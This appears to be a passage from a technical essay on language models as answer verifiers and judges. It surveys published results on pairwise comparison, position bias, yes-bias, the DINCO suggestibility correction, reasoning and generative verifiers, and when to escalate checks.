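On MATH, separate verdicts did slightly worse than majority voting, but adding comparisons raised accuracy above it. The three best solutions there had an average score of nearly 90%, so the separate verdicts did little to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues ran the full procedure only once because of its cost, which they estimated at about $650 per AIME problem before any savings. A gain of one AIME problem or three reasoning problems could easily be luck. The comparisons also gave the model more computation, which might have helped even if it had seen only one solution at a time.

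Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the pool of solutions grew, among problems for which the pool contained at least one correct answer. This happened even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could fool the verifier. Their explanation is that a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct solution that is well argued, and such solutions are easier to verify.

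Comparison helped much less in a second experiment. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases left over from their search, each with one correct and one wrong response, and tested five other commercial models from 2024 on them. The models judged the responses one at a time and also chose between them after being told that at least one was correct.

Their published rates make it possible to work out whether seeing both responses helped. Suppose an observer uses only the separate verdicts, picks whichever response the model accepted, and tosses a coin if it accepted both or neither. The expected accuracy is

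½ × (1 + share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted)

If comparison helps the model locate errors, its actual choices should be more accurate than this.

| Model | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Expected from separate verdicts | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 69.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
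| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 55.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 43.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 31.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did better at comparing responses than expected from its separate verdicts. Comparison made almost no difference for three models, and GPT-4o did worse than chance. These results are surprising because the comparison prompt also suggested looking for disagreements between the responses. A disagreement can show a model where to look, but the model still has to work out which response is right.

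These models are old, and more recent evidence favours comparison. In *$V_1$* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B was better at picking correct solutions to programming problems when it compared them in pairs than when it scored each one alone. The paper attributes this to poor calibration across prompts, since scores given in isolation varied a lot and were often too high for plausible but wrong solutions.

Like a multiple-choice question, a comparison doesn't show whether the model would accept either answer by itself. The usual model of pairwise choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes this explicit. It gives each candidate a strength s, and the probability of choosing candidate 1 over candidate 2 is

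1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the probability unchanged, so two excellent answers and two terrible ones can produce the same choices. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a related problem, the "pairwise–pointwise gap", in which a model's choices look decisive even though its separate scores for the two answers are almost equal. A strong preference for Monroe over Adams is therefore no evidence that the model believes Monroe was the third president.

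### Position bias

A model comparing two answers may favour the first or second slot, just as it may favour option (A) in a True/False prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested for this position bias by swapping the order of 1,120 pairs of answers and counting how often the judgment failed to reverse. The failure rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Random inconsistency contributes to these rates, but a judge choosing at random between two answers would fail only half the time, so the Llama model's rate suggests a preference for one of the slots.

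*BayesJudge* (2026) also records which slot the judge favoured when comparing the quality of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave contradictory judgments on 908 pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of those pairs and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second slot, choosing it both times in 68 pairs and the first slot both times in 38.

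The newest models may have largely overcome position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the 2026 language models it tested as judges, but found it in every "typed decision model" it considered as a cheaper replacement. This is compatible with the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in 2025. It would still be unwise to assume that a new model is free of position bias, because earlier work summarised in *DIAL* (2026) found that the bias also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

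The remedy is again to ask twice with the order swapped. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies it to graded verdicts, coded from +2 ("A much better") through 0 (a tie) to −2 ("B much better"). If q is the preference for the answer that starts in slot A, and b is the preference for slot A itself, then

verdict in the original order = q + b

verdict after the swap = −q + b

Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, the judge's preference between the answers, and half their sum is b, its preference for slot B. For a DeepSeek judge, q averaged 0.52 points and b averaged 0.33, so the slot mattered more than half as much as the content.

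The paper acknowledges that the calculation becomes inaccurate near the ends of the scale. Suppose the true values are q = 2 and b = 1. The first verdict should be +3, but the scale stops at +2, and the second is −1. The formula then gives q = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which underestimates both.

If the model's probabilities are available, an observer can average the probability of choosing an answer over both orders, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* does. But when position bias is very strong, averaging probabilities can hide a difference in quality. Suppose one answer's quality gives it a logit advantage of 1, and being in slot B gives either answer an advantage of 5. The better answer wins with a probability of 0.02 in slot A and more than 0.99 in slot B. The average is 0.51, which makes the two answers look almost equally good. Averaging the logits, −4 and 6, recovers the advantage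 of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

An observer who sees only the chosen answers has less information. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, keeps the choice if the two results agree, and picks at random if they don't. It also lets the judge express no preference, because both answers may be right or both wrong, and forcing a choice would then only add noise.

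Asking about every pair in both orders soon requires a large number of comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by arranging the candidates in a random ring and first comparing only neighbours. Each candidate appears once in slot A and once in slot B, so the position bias cancels out on average, though not within any single comparison. The best few candidates from the ring are then compared with all the others. With 20 candidates and three finalists, this takes 74 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair once would take 190.

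Kwok and colleagues use a hybrid prompt that shows the judge two candidates together but asks for a separate score for each on a 20-point scale. Asking for a single score per candidate led to ties in 27% of comparisons on a set of programming tasks, so they average the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each score token, which makes exact ties much rarer. They then rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1 and put them into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the rescaled averages can differ by at most 1, the resulting probability can't exceed about 0.73, however much better one candidate looks. This probability is useful for ranking candidates, but it doesn't measure the judge's confidence that the winner is correct.

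Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove biases unrelated to position, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for a style of presentation from its assessment of quality, so any correction requires a further assumption. Among fifteen judges, the paper found a strong preference for wordy answers in the cheap models and none in the frontier models.

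### Separate verdicts and the tendency to say yes

Judging each candidate in its own prompt avoids position bias and lets the model reject every candidate. It also prevents the model from counting votes, because no prompt shows how often an answer came up. Zhao and colleagues describe an AIME problem for which only one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 reached the wrong answer, 1. Yet 601 received a score of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the answer 1. The model reasoned at length before each verdict, because the prompt told it to rewrite the solution as a formal proof and search it for errors.

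The same example shows the main weakness of separate verdicts, that they can be inconsistent with one another. Only one of the model's 15 proposed answers could be right, but their scores add up to 4.44. A wrong answer, 6, scored 0.76, which would look like fairly strong support to anyone who saw only that verdict.

Scores like these could come from a yes-bias. For example, on the responses that Zhao and colleagues collected, GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct ones but also 69.0% of the wrong ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89.6% and 77.5%, respectively. Both models accepted most responses, and whether a response was correct made little difference. The responses were unusually difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models accepted wrong responses so much more often than they rejected correct ones, since a model that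 can't tell whether a response is right could just as well reject it.

An earlier experiment compared yes/no questions with open ones. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had Llama 65B draft a list of answers, write questions to check each item, answer those questions and then revise the list. If the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, an open question would be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" A yes/no question would include the claim by asking whether she was born in New York.

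The test used 55 requests for lists, such as a list of Mexican animated horror films. When the model answered each check in a separate prompt, 22% of the items in the final lists were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. A fixed yes/no question, asking whether the item answered the original request, gave 16%. When the model answered the checks with its draft still in view, both open and yes/no questions gave 15%. This would make sense if having the claim in the prompt makes the checks less reliable, because the draft contains the claim even when the question doesn't.

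The difference of three percentage points is small and comes from a model that is now very old. The experiment measured the accuracy of the final lists, not how often the model said "yes". Dhuliawala and colleagues add that ChatGPT tended to agree with facts phrased as yes/no questions whether they were right or wrong, but they call their examples anecdotal.

### Correcting for suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that a model's yes-bias is strongest on unfamiliar topics. They use "suggestibility" to mean the rise in a model's confidence in a claim because the claim appears in the prompt. In their example, a model that knows nothing about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to 1980 as his birth year in one prompt and 60% to 1990 in another. They point out that this may not be strictly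 irrational, because each prompt contains different information. Someone who asks about 1980 may have a reason for picking that year.

Their method, DINCO (short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence), estimates how much the claims have gained from being in the prompt and corrects for it. It assumes that the model has an underlying confidence p(c) in each claim c, and that the observed P(True), written s(c), is a multiple of it:

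s(c) = β × p(c)

The multiplier β can differ between questions, but DINCO assumes it is the same for all rival answers to one question. If exactly one answer must be true, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so the observed scores add up to β. Dividing each score by that total recovers the underlying confidence.

Suppose a model is asked separately about three rival birth years, 1980, 1990 and 1985, and gives "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 1.5, so dividing each by the total gives corrected values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The model therefore rates 1980 and 1990 as equally likely, and neither as more likely than not. The original score for 1980 alone would have suggested that the model rated that year above 50%.

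The method divides the scores by their total only when that total is more than 1. If the three years score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.4, and dividing by it would raise the first score to 0.5. But a low total may just mean that none of the three years is right, or that the model doesn't treat any of them as right, so the method leaves these scores unchanged.

To find rival answers, DINCO uses those that the model itself is most likely to generate. Some of these may be different wordings of the same answer, which would inflate the total. A small additional model therefore estimates whether each pair of answers agree or contradict each other, and DINCO uses its estimates to weight the scores. An answer that appears in two equivalent forms gets a weight of about one half for each. A rival that doesn't contradict the main answer gets a weight near zero. The full formula for the main answer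 c₀ is

corrected score = s(c₀) / max(1, s(c₀) + sum over rivals of s(c) × uniqueness(c) × contradiction(c))

For example, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. The model answered "A gun" and gave it a P(True) of 1.00. In separate prompts, it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.92 to a set of keys. It gave 0.99 to a jar of pickles and 1.00 to a jar of pickled gherkins, but the method counted each of these at about half weight. "A secret weapon" scored 0.97 but added almost nothing to the total, because it is compatible with a gun. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 lowered the confidence in "A gun" from 1.00 to 0.17.

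Larger models can be just as inconsistent. Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia for three years. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years he served and, in separate prompts, had it state its confidence in each possible answer as a percentage. It stated either 80% or 100% for every whole number from one to ten.

In its last step, DINCO averages the corrected score with self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. If 60% of the model's sampled answers are 1980 and 20% are 1990, the final scores for those years are 0.5 and 0.3, which breaks the tie. DINCO adds self-consistency because generation and verification often favour different answers. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

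### Does the correction work?

If a model is most suggestible where it lacks knowledge, its scores for rival answers should have a higher total on questions it gets wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they generated ten candidate answers, obtained P(True) for each candidate in a separate prompt, and added up the weighted scores.

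A well-calibrated model that recognised the limits of its knowledge would have totals near 1 on the questions it answered correctly and near 0 on the others. Some wrongly answered questions did have totals near 0, but the mean and median totals were higher for wrongly answered questions than for correctly answered ones. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions meant to be hard for frontier models. A constant yes-bias doesn't explain this, because it would raise both groups' totals by a similar amount, and the correctly answered questions would still have higher totals. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that some of those answers were educated guesses.

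DINCO improved calibration in most of the tests. The table gives the expected calibration error, followed by the AUROC. The two Qwen models answered TriviaQA questions, and GPT-4.1 answered SimpleQA questions. "Answer probability" is the probability of the model generating its answer.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.547 / 0.644 |
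| P(True), corrected | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.164 / 0.729 |
| Answer probability | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.104 / 0.774 | 0.263 / 0.800 |
| DINCO | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.177 / 0.835 | 0.089 / 0.786 |

The correction improved both measures for all three models, even before averaging with self-consistency. Each question has its own total, so the correction can change the order of answers to different questions, which temperature scaling of a two-way verdict cannot do. The higher AUROC therefore means the total contains information about which answers are wrong.

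DINCO reduced the calibration error by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with answer probability, the best existing method on these questions. The reduction varied a lot between models. On SimpleQA, it was 0.174 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.010 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Qwen3-1.7B, DINCO had a larger error than answer probability because it averages the corrected P(True) with self-consistency. The corrected P(True) on its own had the smallest error of all.

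Without the weights, the calibration error of the corrected P(True) for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than making no correction. A likely reason is that when a model can answer a question well, it generates several wordings of the same answer. If each wording counts as a rival, the correction lowers P(True) for that answer even though the wordings mean the same thing.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also argue that the candidates have to appear in separate prompts. A model that sees them all together can make its probabilities add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides any inconsistency. They tested this by asking models for ten guesses in one reply, with a probability for each. Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.604 with this method, compared with 0.791 when it stated its confidence in its answer in a separate prompt. Gemma-3-4B, however, did somewhat better when it gave all its guesses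 together (0.786 compared with 0.731).

### When rival answers do not share a multiplier

DINCO assumes that one multiplier applies to all the rival answers, which can't be exactly right because a probability can't exceed 1. In the cello example, the estimated multiplier is 5.91, so any answer in which the model had an underlying confidence above 0.17 would need a P(True) greater than 1. Instead, the scores cluster at the top of the scale and the differences between them disappear. The model's underlying confidence may have been higher for the gun than for the bomb, but both scored 1.00, and dividing both scores by the same number doesn't recover the difference.

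The multiplier may also depend on how familiar each answer is. Suppose the model's underlying confidence is 0.7 in 1980, 0.2 in 1990 and 0.1 in 1985. It has some evidence for 1980, so seeing that year in a prompt multiplies its confidence by only 1.2. It lacks such evidence for the other two years, so seeing either one triples its confidence. The observed scores are then 0.84, 0.6 and 0.3, and dividing each by their sum, 1.74, gives corrected values of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.17. These values rank the years correctly but make the model look much less sure of 1980 than it is.

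The total also tends to grow with the number of rival answers. If each additional wrong answer gets a score of 0.2, adding five of them raises the total by 1, even though the model has no new information about the question. For the AIME problem, dividing by the total for all 15 answers would have reduced the correct answer's score from 0.98 to 0.22. The correct answer would still have ranked first, but it would have fallen below an acceptance cutoff of 0.5.

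The score in the cello example may be overcorrected. The answer key says "A machine gun", and Wang and Stengel-Eskin say it is unclear whether "A gun" is specific enough to count as correct. A corrected score of 0.17 seems low for an answer that is at least nearly right. But there is little reason to trust the model's judgment about the gun when it also accepts pickles and gherkins.

The method can't detect a firm misconception either. If a model affirms the wrong birth year with a score of 0.95 and rejects all the others, its scores add up to about 1, so the correction has little effect. Averaging with self-consistency won't help if the model also gives the same wrong year each time it answers the question.

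## What does reasoning add to the verdict?

A verifier can write a chain of thought before its verdict, which lets it work something out first. The candidate answer can also come with the reasoning that led to it, which gives the verifier evidence but also more text in favour of the candidate. Gemini 1.5 Pro had both kinds of reasoning when it judged its 200 solutions to a contest problem, since each candidate was a worked solution and the model wrote a critique before giving its verdict.

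Room to reason matters because a direct verdict comes from a single pass through the network, which has the same number of layers however hard the question is. One pass may be enough to confirm that George Washington was the first US president. To confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, a model may do better to write that 83 × 100 is 8,300, subtract 249 and compare, because it can use each written result in later steps.

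*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges that think before their verdict with judges that don't. The thinking judges averaged 84.45 on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test for judges, and the others averaged 75.57. Adding worked examples or grading rules to the prompt helped the non-thinking judges, but they still scored lower. These averages don't show what the models did in their chains of thought or on which questions thinking helped.

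### Four ways to check an answer

A verifier can solve the problem again and compare results, go through the candidate's steps one at a time, put the answer back into the original conditions, or recall facts that bear on it. Models do these things without being told to. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts the sentences in models' mathematical reasoning by function, and its signs of verifying include "Plugging it back in..." and "Let's try another way to verify". (A sentence that looks like a check may have no influence on the verdict, which is a separate problem.)

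**Solving again** works for any question the verifier can answer, and it needs only the candidate's final answer. However, the verifier accepts a right answer only when it reaches that answer itself, so if it solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, it accepts only 40% of right answers. It still rejects most wrong answers, because it accepts one only if it happens to make a mistake that gives the same result.

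Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found much the same pattern. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, with a chain of thought before each verdict. The models accepted a steadily larger share of right answers as the problems got easier. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended much more on which model had written the answer, because errors by strong models were harder to catch. This agrees with the 2022 finding that every judge did better on answers from smaller models.

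A verifier that is better at solving problems is usually better at judging answers, but Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship varies with the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, greater solving ability made little difference to verification. On medium problems, verification improved along with solving ability, and on hard problems it improved only once solving ability had passed a threshold.

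**Checking step by step** requires a candidate answer that shows its steps. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a verification prompt that forbids the verifier from writing a new full solution. It instructs the verifier to check whether each algebraic step is valid, whether the theorems apply, and whether the final statement agrees with the earlier steps.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea formally. The verifier receives a problem and the first few steps of a solution, and outputs YES if the latest step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It runs on the first step, then the first two, and so on. It accepts the solution if every output is YES, and otherwise reports the first NO as the location of the error. It can accept a wrong step (a soundness error) or reject a correct one (a completeness error).

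Small completeness errors add up over a long solution. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, will reject about a third of correct 20-step solutions. Balcan and colleagues still regard soundness errors as more serious when a verifier guides the writing of a solution, because later steps build on the mistake, whereas a wrongly rejected step can be tried again. They also prove that, for some classes of verifier, tolerating one more soundness error can prevent arbitrarily many completeness errors. They acknowledge a gap in their definition, which matters for verdicts on answers because every step can be valid even though the solution makes no progress towards answering the question.

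*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems and compared their verdicts on each step with those of human annotators. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. The difference between these shares equals the share of steps that were wrong and caught, minus the share that were right and wrongly flagged, so it is zero for a verifier that accepts everything. The result therefore means that the models flagged more wrong steps than right ones, but not that they could check every step they were unable to write.

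**Putting the answer back into the problem** is the most reliable check where it applies. An example from Balcan and colleagues asks for a number y of at least 1 such that √(y − 1) = 4. If the candidate is 17, the verifier only has to confirm that √16 is 4, regardless of how 17 was found. Factors, roots of equations and crossword answers can be checked the same way. But the check covers only the conditions that the verifier tests. It can confirm that a number satisfies an equation without showing that it is the smallest one that does, and a word problem about a household budget may leave nothing to test without redoing the sum.

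**Recalling facts** is the weakest of the four. It can help if the model knows something that conflicts with the candidate answer. For example, remembering that Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago rules her out of a list of politicians born in New York. If the model never learned the fact or anything connected with it, a longer chain of reasoning can't supply it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) argue that a model that lacks the knowledge to judge an answer is also unlikely to be a good judge of the reasoning behind it, but they did not test this.

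*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for it. Qwen3-4B was told to answer questions and then check each answer in at least two ways, such as substituting it back, testing its units or solving by another route. It was to keep the answer if the checks passed and repair it if they failed. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. The checks changed 5.9% of the answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8% from wrong to right.

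On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the same procedure raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%. Most of the gain probably came from completing unfinished attempts, because many first attempts had hit a 4,096-token limit. Doubling the limit raised accuracy to 76.0% without any checking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where only 38 of the 1,319 attempts had hit the limit, checking left accuracy unchanged at 93.4%. It helped with the unfinished attempts but lowered accuracy on the finished ones from 95.7% to 94.6%. Since the model could rewrite its answers, these figures measure checking and repair together, not the accuracy of a yes/no verdict.

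### The generative verifier

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest formal account of a verifier that reasons. Most earlier trained verifiers were classifiers, which read a problem and a solution and produce a number between 0 and 1 without writing anything. Zhang and colleagues instead trained language models to answer a verification prompt in words, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

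The simplest version gives its verdict immediately:

direct score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?")

This is almost the same as P(True), except that it doesn't divide by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". After training, those two tokens should have nearly all the probability, so the difference is slight.

The second version first adds the words "Let's verify step by step." The model samples a chain, the program appends the yes/no question, and the score depends on everything before it:

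reasoned score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, "Let's verify step by step.", chain, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?")

Another chain may give another score, so the third version samples K chains and takes the mean:

average score = (1/K) × sum of the K reasoned scores

Zhang and colleagues normally used 32 chains and averaged their probabilities of "Yes". They call this majority voting, although it doesn't count verdicts. Three chains with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, for example, average 0.65. With enough chains, the average approaches the probability of "Yes" across every chain the model could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. A rare mistake then has little effect, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake the model makes in most of its chains.

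One of their examples comes from GSM8K. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10 a month, along with Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A conventional classifier scored the wrong solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier reached the line about the bundle, calculated the price as $20 × 0.8 and answered "No". Its average score for the solution was 0.0015.

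Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show the method at its best, and two others are less decisive. In one, the solution makes an algebraic slip when rewriting the equation of a line, and the reasoning verifier's average score was 0.438, against 0.827 from the classifier. In the other, the solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units, and the scores were 0.2498 and 0.8414. The reasoning verifier's averages are very close to 14/32 and 8/32, as they would be if nearly every chain gave a score near 0 or 1, with 14 chains accepting the first solution and 8 accepting the second. The averages would then mostly reflect disagreement between chains rather than doubt within each one.

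Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit with best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions to the mathematics problems, and the verifier was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, it rose from 28% to 44.6%, even though the verifier had trained only on GSM8K's much easier problems.

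These gains come from comparing a reasoning verifier with no verifier, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed. The results on MMLU mathematics questions allow a better comparison because they include a classifier trained on the same school problems. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Questions | No verifier | Classifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
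| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The classifier alone accounts for most of the improvement. Reasoning added only half a point on the easiest questions but 3.5 points on the hardest, where there is more to work out. Switching from a number to a word probably explains little of the gain, since the direct version of the generative verifier did about as well as the classifiers or slightly better.

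### What the verifier learned from its labels

The generative verifier's training gives reason to doubt that its "No" to Tim's $42 reflects a judgment Gemma already held before that training. An answer key determined whether the verdict for each training solution should be "Yes" or "No", and training adjusted the model's parameters to make that verdict more likely.

Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training chains for the school problems, and none of the training chains came from Gemma. Gemini's prompt included a reference solution that reached the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues then discarded the chains that ended in the wrong verdict. They included the reference solution because a model that guesses gets half its verdicts right, so bad reasoning often survives this filter. Chains written with a reference solution produced a much better verifier than chains written without one.

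The trained verdict therefore shows what the model has learned to detect. The original Gemma might have accepted the $42 solution if simply asked whether it was correct. Training may have brought out an ability the model already had, which would fit its improvement on MATH problems unlike any in the training set. But even then, the original model didn't necessarily regard the solution as wrong, so one would have to ask it to find out its verdict.

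A verifier that is only prompted avoids this problem, at least in part, because nobody has trained it to give these particular verdicts. But in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro was less accurate at verifying GSM8K solutions than the Gemma verifiers they had trained, even though Gemini was the more capable model and used the same number of chains. They concluded that training was necessary.

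### Verifiers in 2026

More recent training methods let the model write its own reasoning chains. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model solved mathematics problems, then judged its own solutions and earned a reward whenever its verdict agreed with the answer key. The researchers dropped problems that the model never solved, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict. For comparison, they trained the same models only to solve problems.

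All the models then judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how many of their verdicts were right.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify helped all three models, especially the smallest. Training to solve had uneven effects, though for the largest model it worked nearly as well as training to verify. Chen and colleagues tested no larger models and used only mathematics problems, so it isn't clear whether solving and verifying remain separate abilities in models the size of commercial systems.

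*To Mix or To Merge* seems to contradict them. In its experiments, models became better at judging final answers as reinforcement learning made them better at solving problems. But these models were judging their own answers, and a lenient verifier scores higher when more of the answers are right. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having every model judge the same solutions. When the models in *To Mix or To Merge* had to judge whether a piece of reasoning was sufficient, better solvers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.53). Models trained on tasks with many rounds of tool use were an exception.

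Training a model to verify answers also changes how it solves problems. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on verdicts. It solved 38.4% of problems on average, almost the same as the 38.9% for the model trained to solve them, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Verification training evidently changes more than the model's verdicts, which is another reason not to treat those verdicts as a record of what the original model believed.

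Prompted verifiers have improved too. Kwok and colleagues report that their general-purpose verifier, which needs no training, gave better results than earlier systems on programming, robotics and medical tasks. It averages its 20-point scores over repeated runs and several criteria. Averaging over repeated runs serves the same purpose as averaging over 32 chains in the generative verifier.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt at a programming task above a failed one. Going from one run to 16 raised the rate from 74.7% to 77.4%. Judging by three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. These gains are useful but small, and repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

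When such a verifier can't run the code itself, it looks for evidence that the code was tested. In one of their cases, two attempts to speed up a database query both produced a faster version. One attempt had waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs, while the other had never tested its version on the actual database. The verifier's reasoning identified this difference but hedged in describing it, so the two attempts could easily have received the same score on a coarse scale.

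The 2024 comparison is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss verifiers that are only prompted. These results don't show that training has become unnecessary, though, because Kwok and colleagues used different models and tasks from Zhang and colleagues.

### Deciding when to check further

If checking can make correct answers wrong, it makes sense to check only the doubtful ones. Dip and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a check would repair an error, using signals such as whether the first attempt had run out of tokens. On GSM8K, the model triggered checks on 3.0% of problems, and accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 93.4% when either all or none of the answers were checked. Allowing a longer first attempt worked as well and used fewer tokens.

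Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best policy for a calibrated score w when a costlier check can settle the matter. Suppose that a wrong acceptance is as bad as paying for ten such checks, and a wrong rejection as bad as paying for four. Measured in checks, the expected costs are

accept: 10 × (1 − w)

reject: 4 × w

check: 1

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when the score is above 0.9, rejecting has the lowest when it is below 0.25, and answers with scores in between should go to the more resource-intensive check. If a calibrated score were always 0.5, every answer would go to that check. The score saves work only if it is often near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

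Their more expensive check is something like a human expert, whose judgment is treated as final. A verifier that uses chain of thought isn't reliable enough to be treated that way. Sending it the doubtful cases may still be worthwhile, but the calculation has to include its mistakes.

### Showing the verifier someone else's reasoning

Tu and colleagues tested whether seeing the reasoning behind an answer helps a verifier judge it. Four models answered 500 questions from each of several collections, and ten judges assessed the answers, once with only the answer and once with the answerer's chain of thought as well. The judges had to reply with one word, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

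Seeing the reasoning made weak judges accept far more answers. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the factual questions from Natural Questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more selective when it saw the reasoning, and its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

Agreement with the answer key is a poor measure of the judges because so few of the answers were right. A judge that always returned "uncertain" would have agreed with the key on 76.8% of them. The table shows how often each judge accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures. In each cell, the first number is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

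| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers after seeing the reasoning, but it also stopped accepting more than a third of the right ones. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy at these rates would be about 81% without the reasoning and 74% with it. The reasoning made Claude stricter, which helped because most of the answers it was given were wrong, but it did not make Claude better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3.1 would improve slightly, from 73% to 76%, while Qwen3-8B would fall from 67% to 55%.

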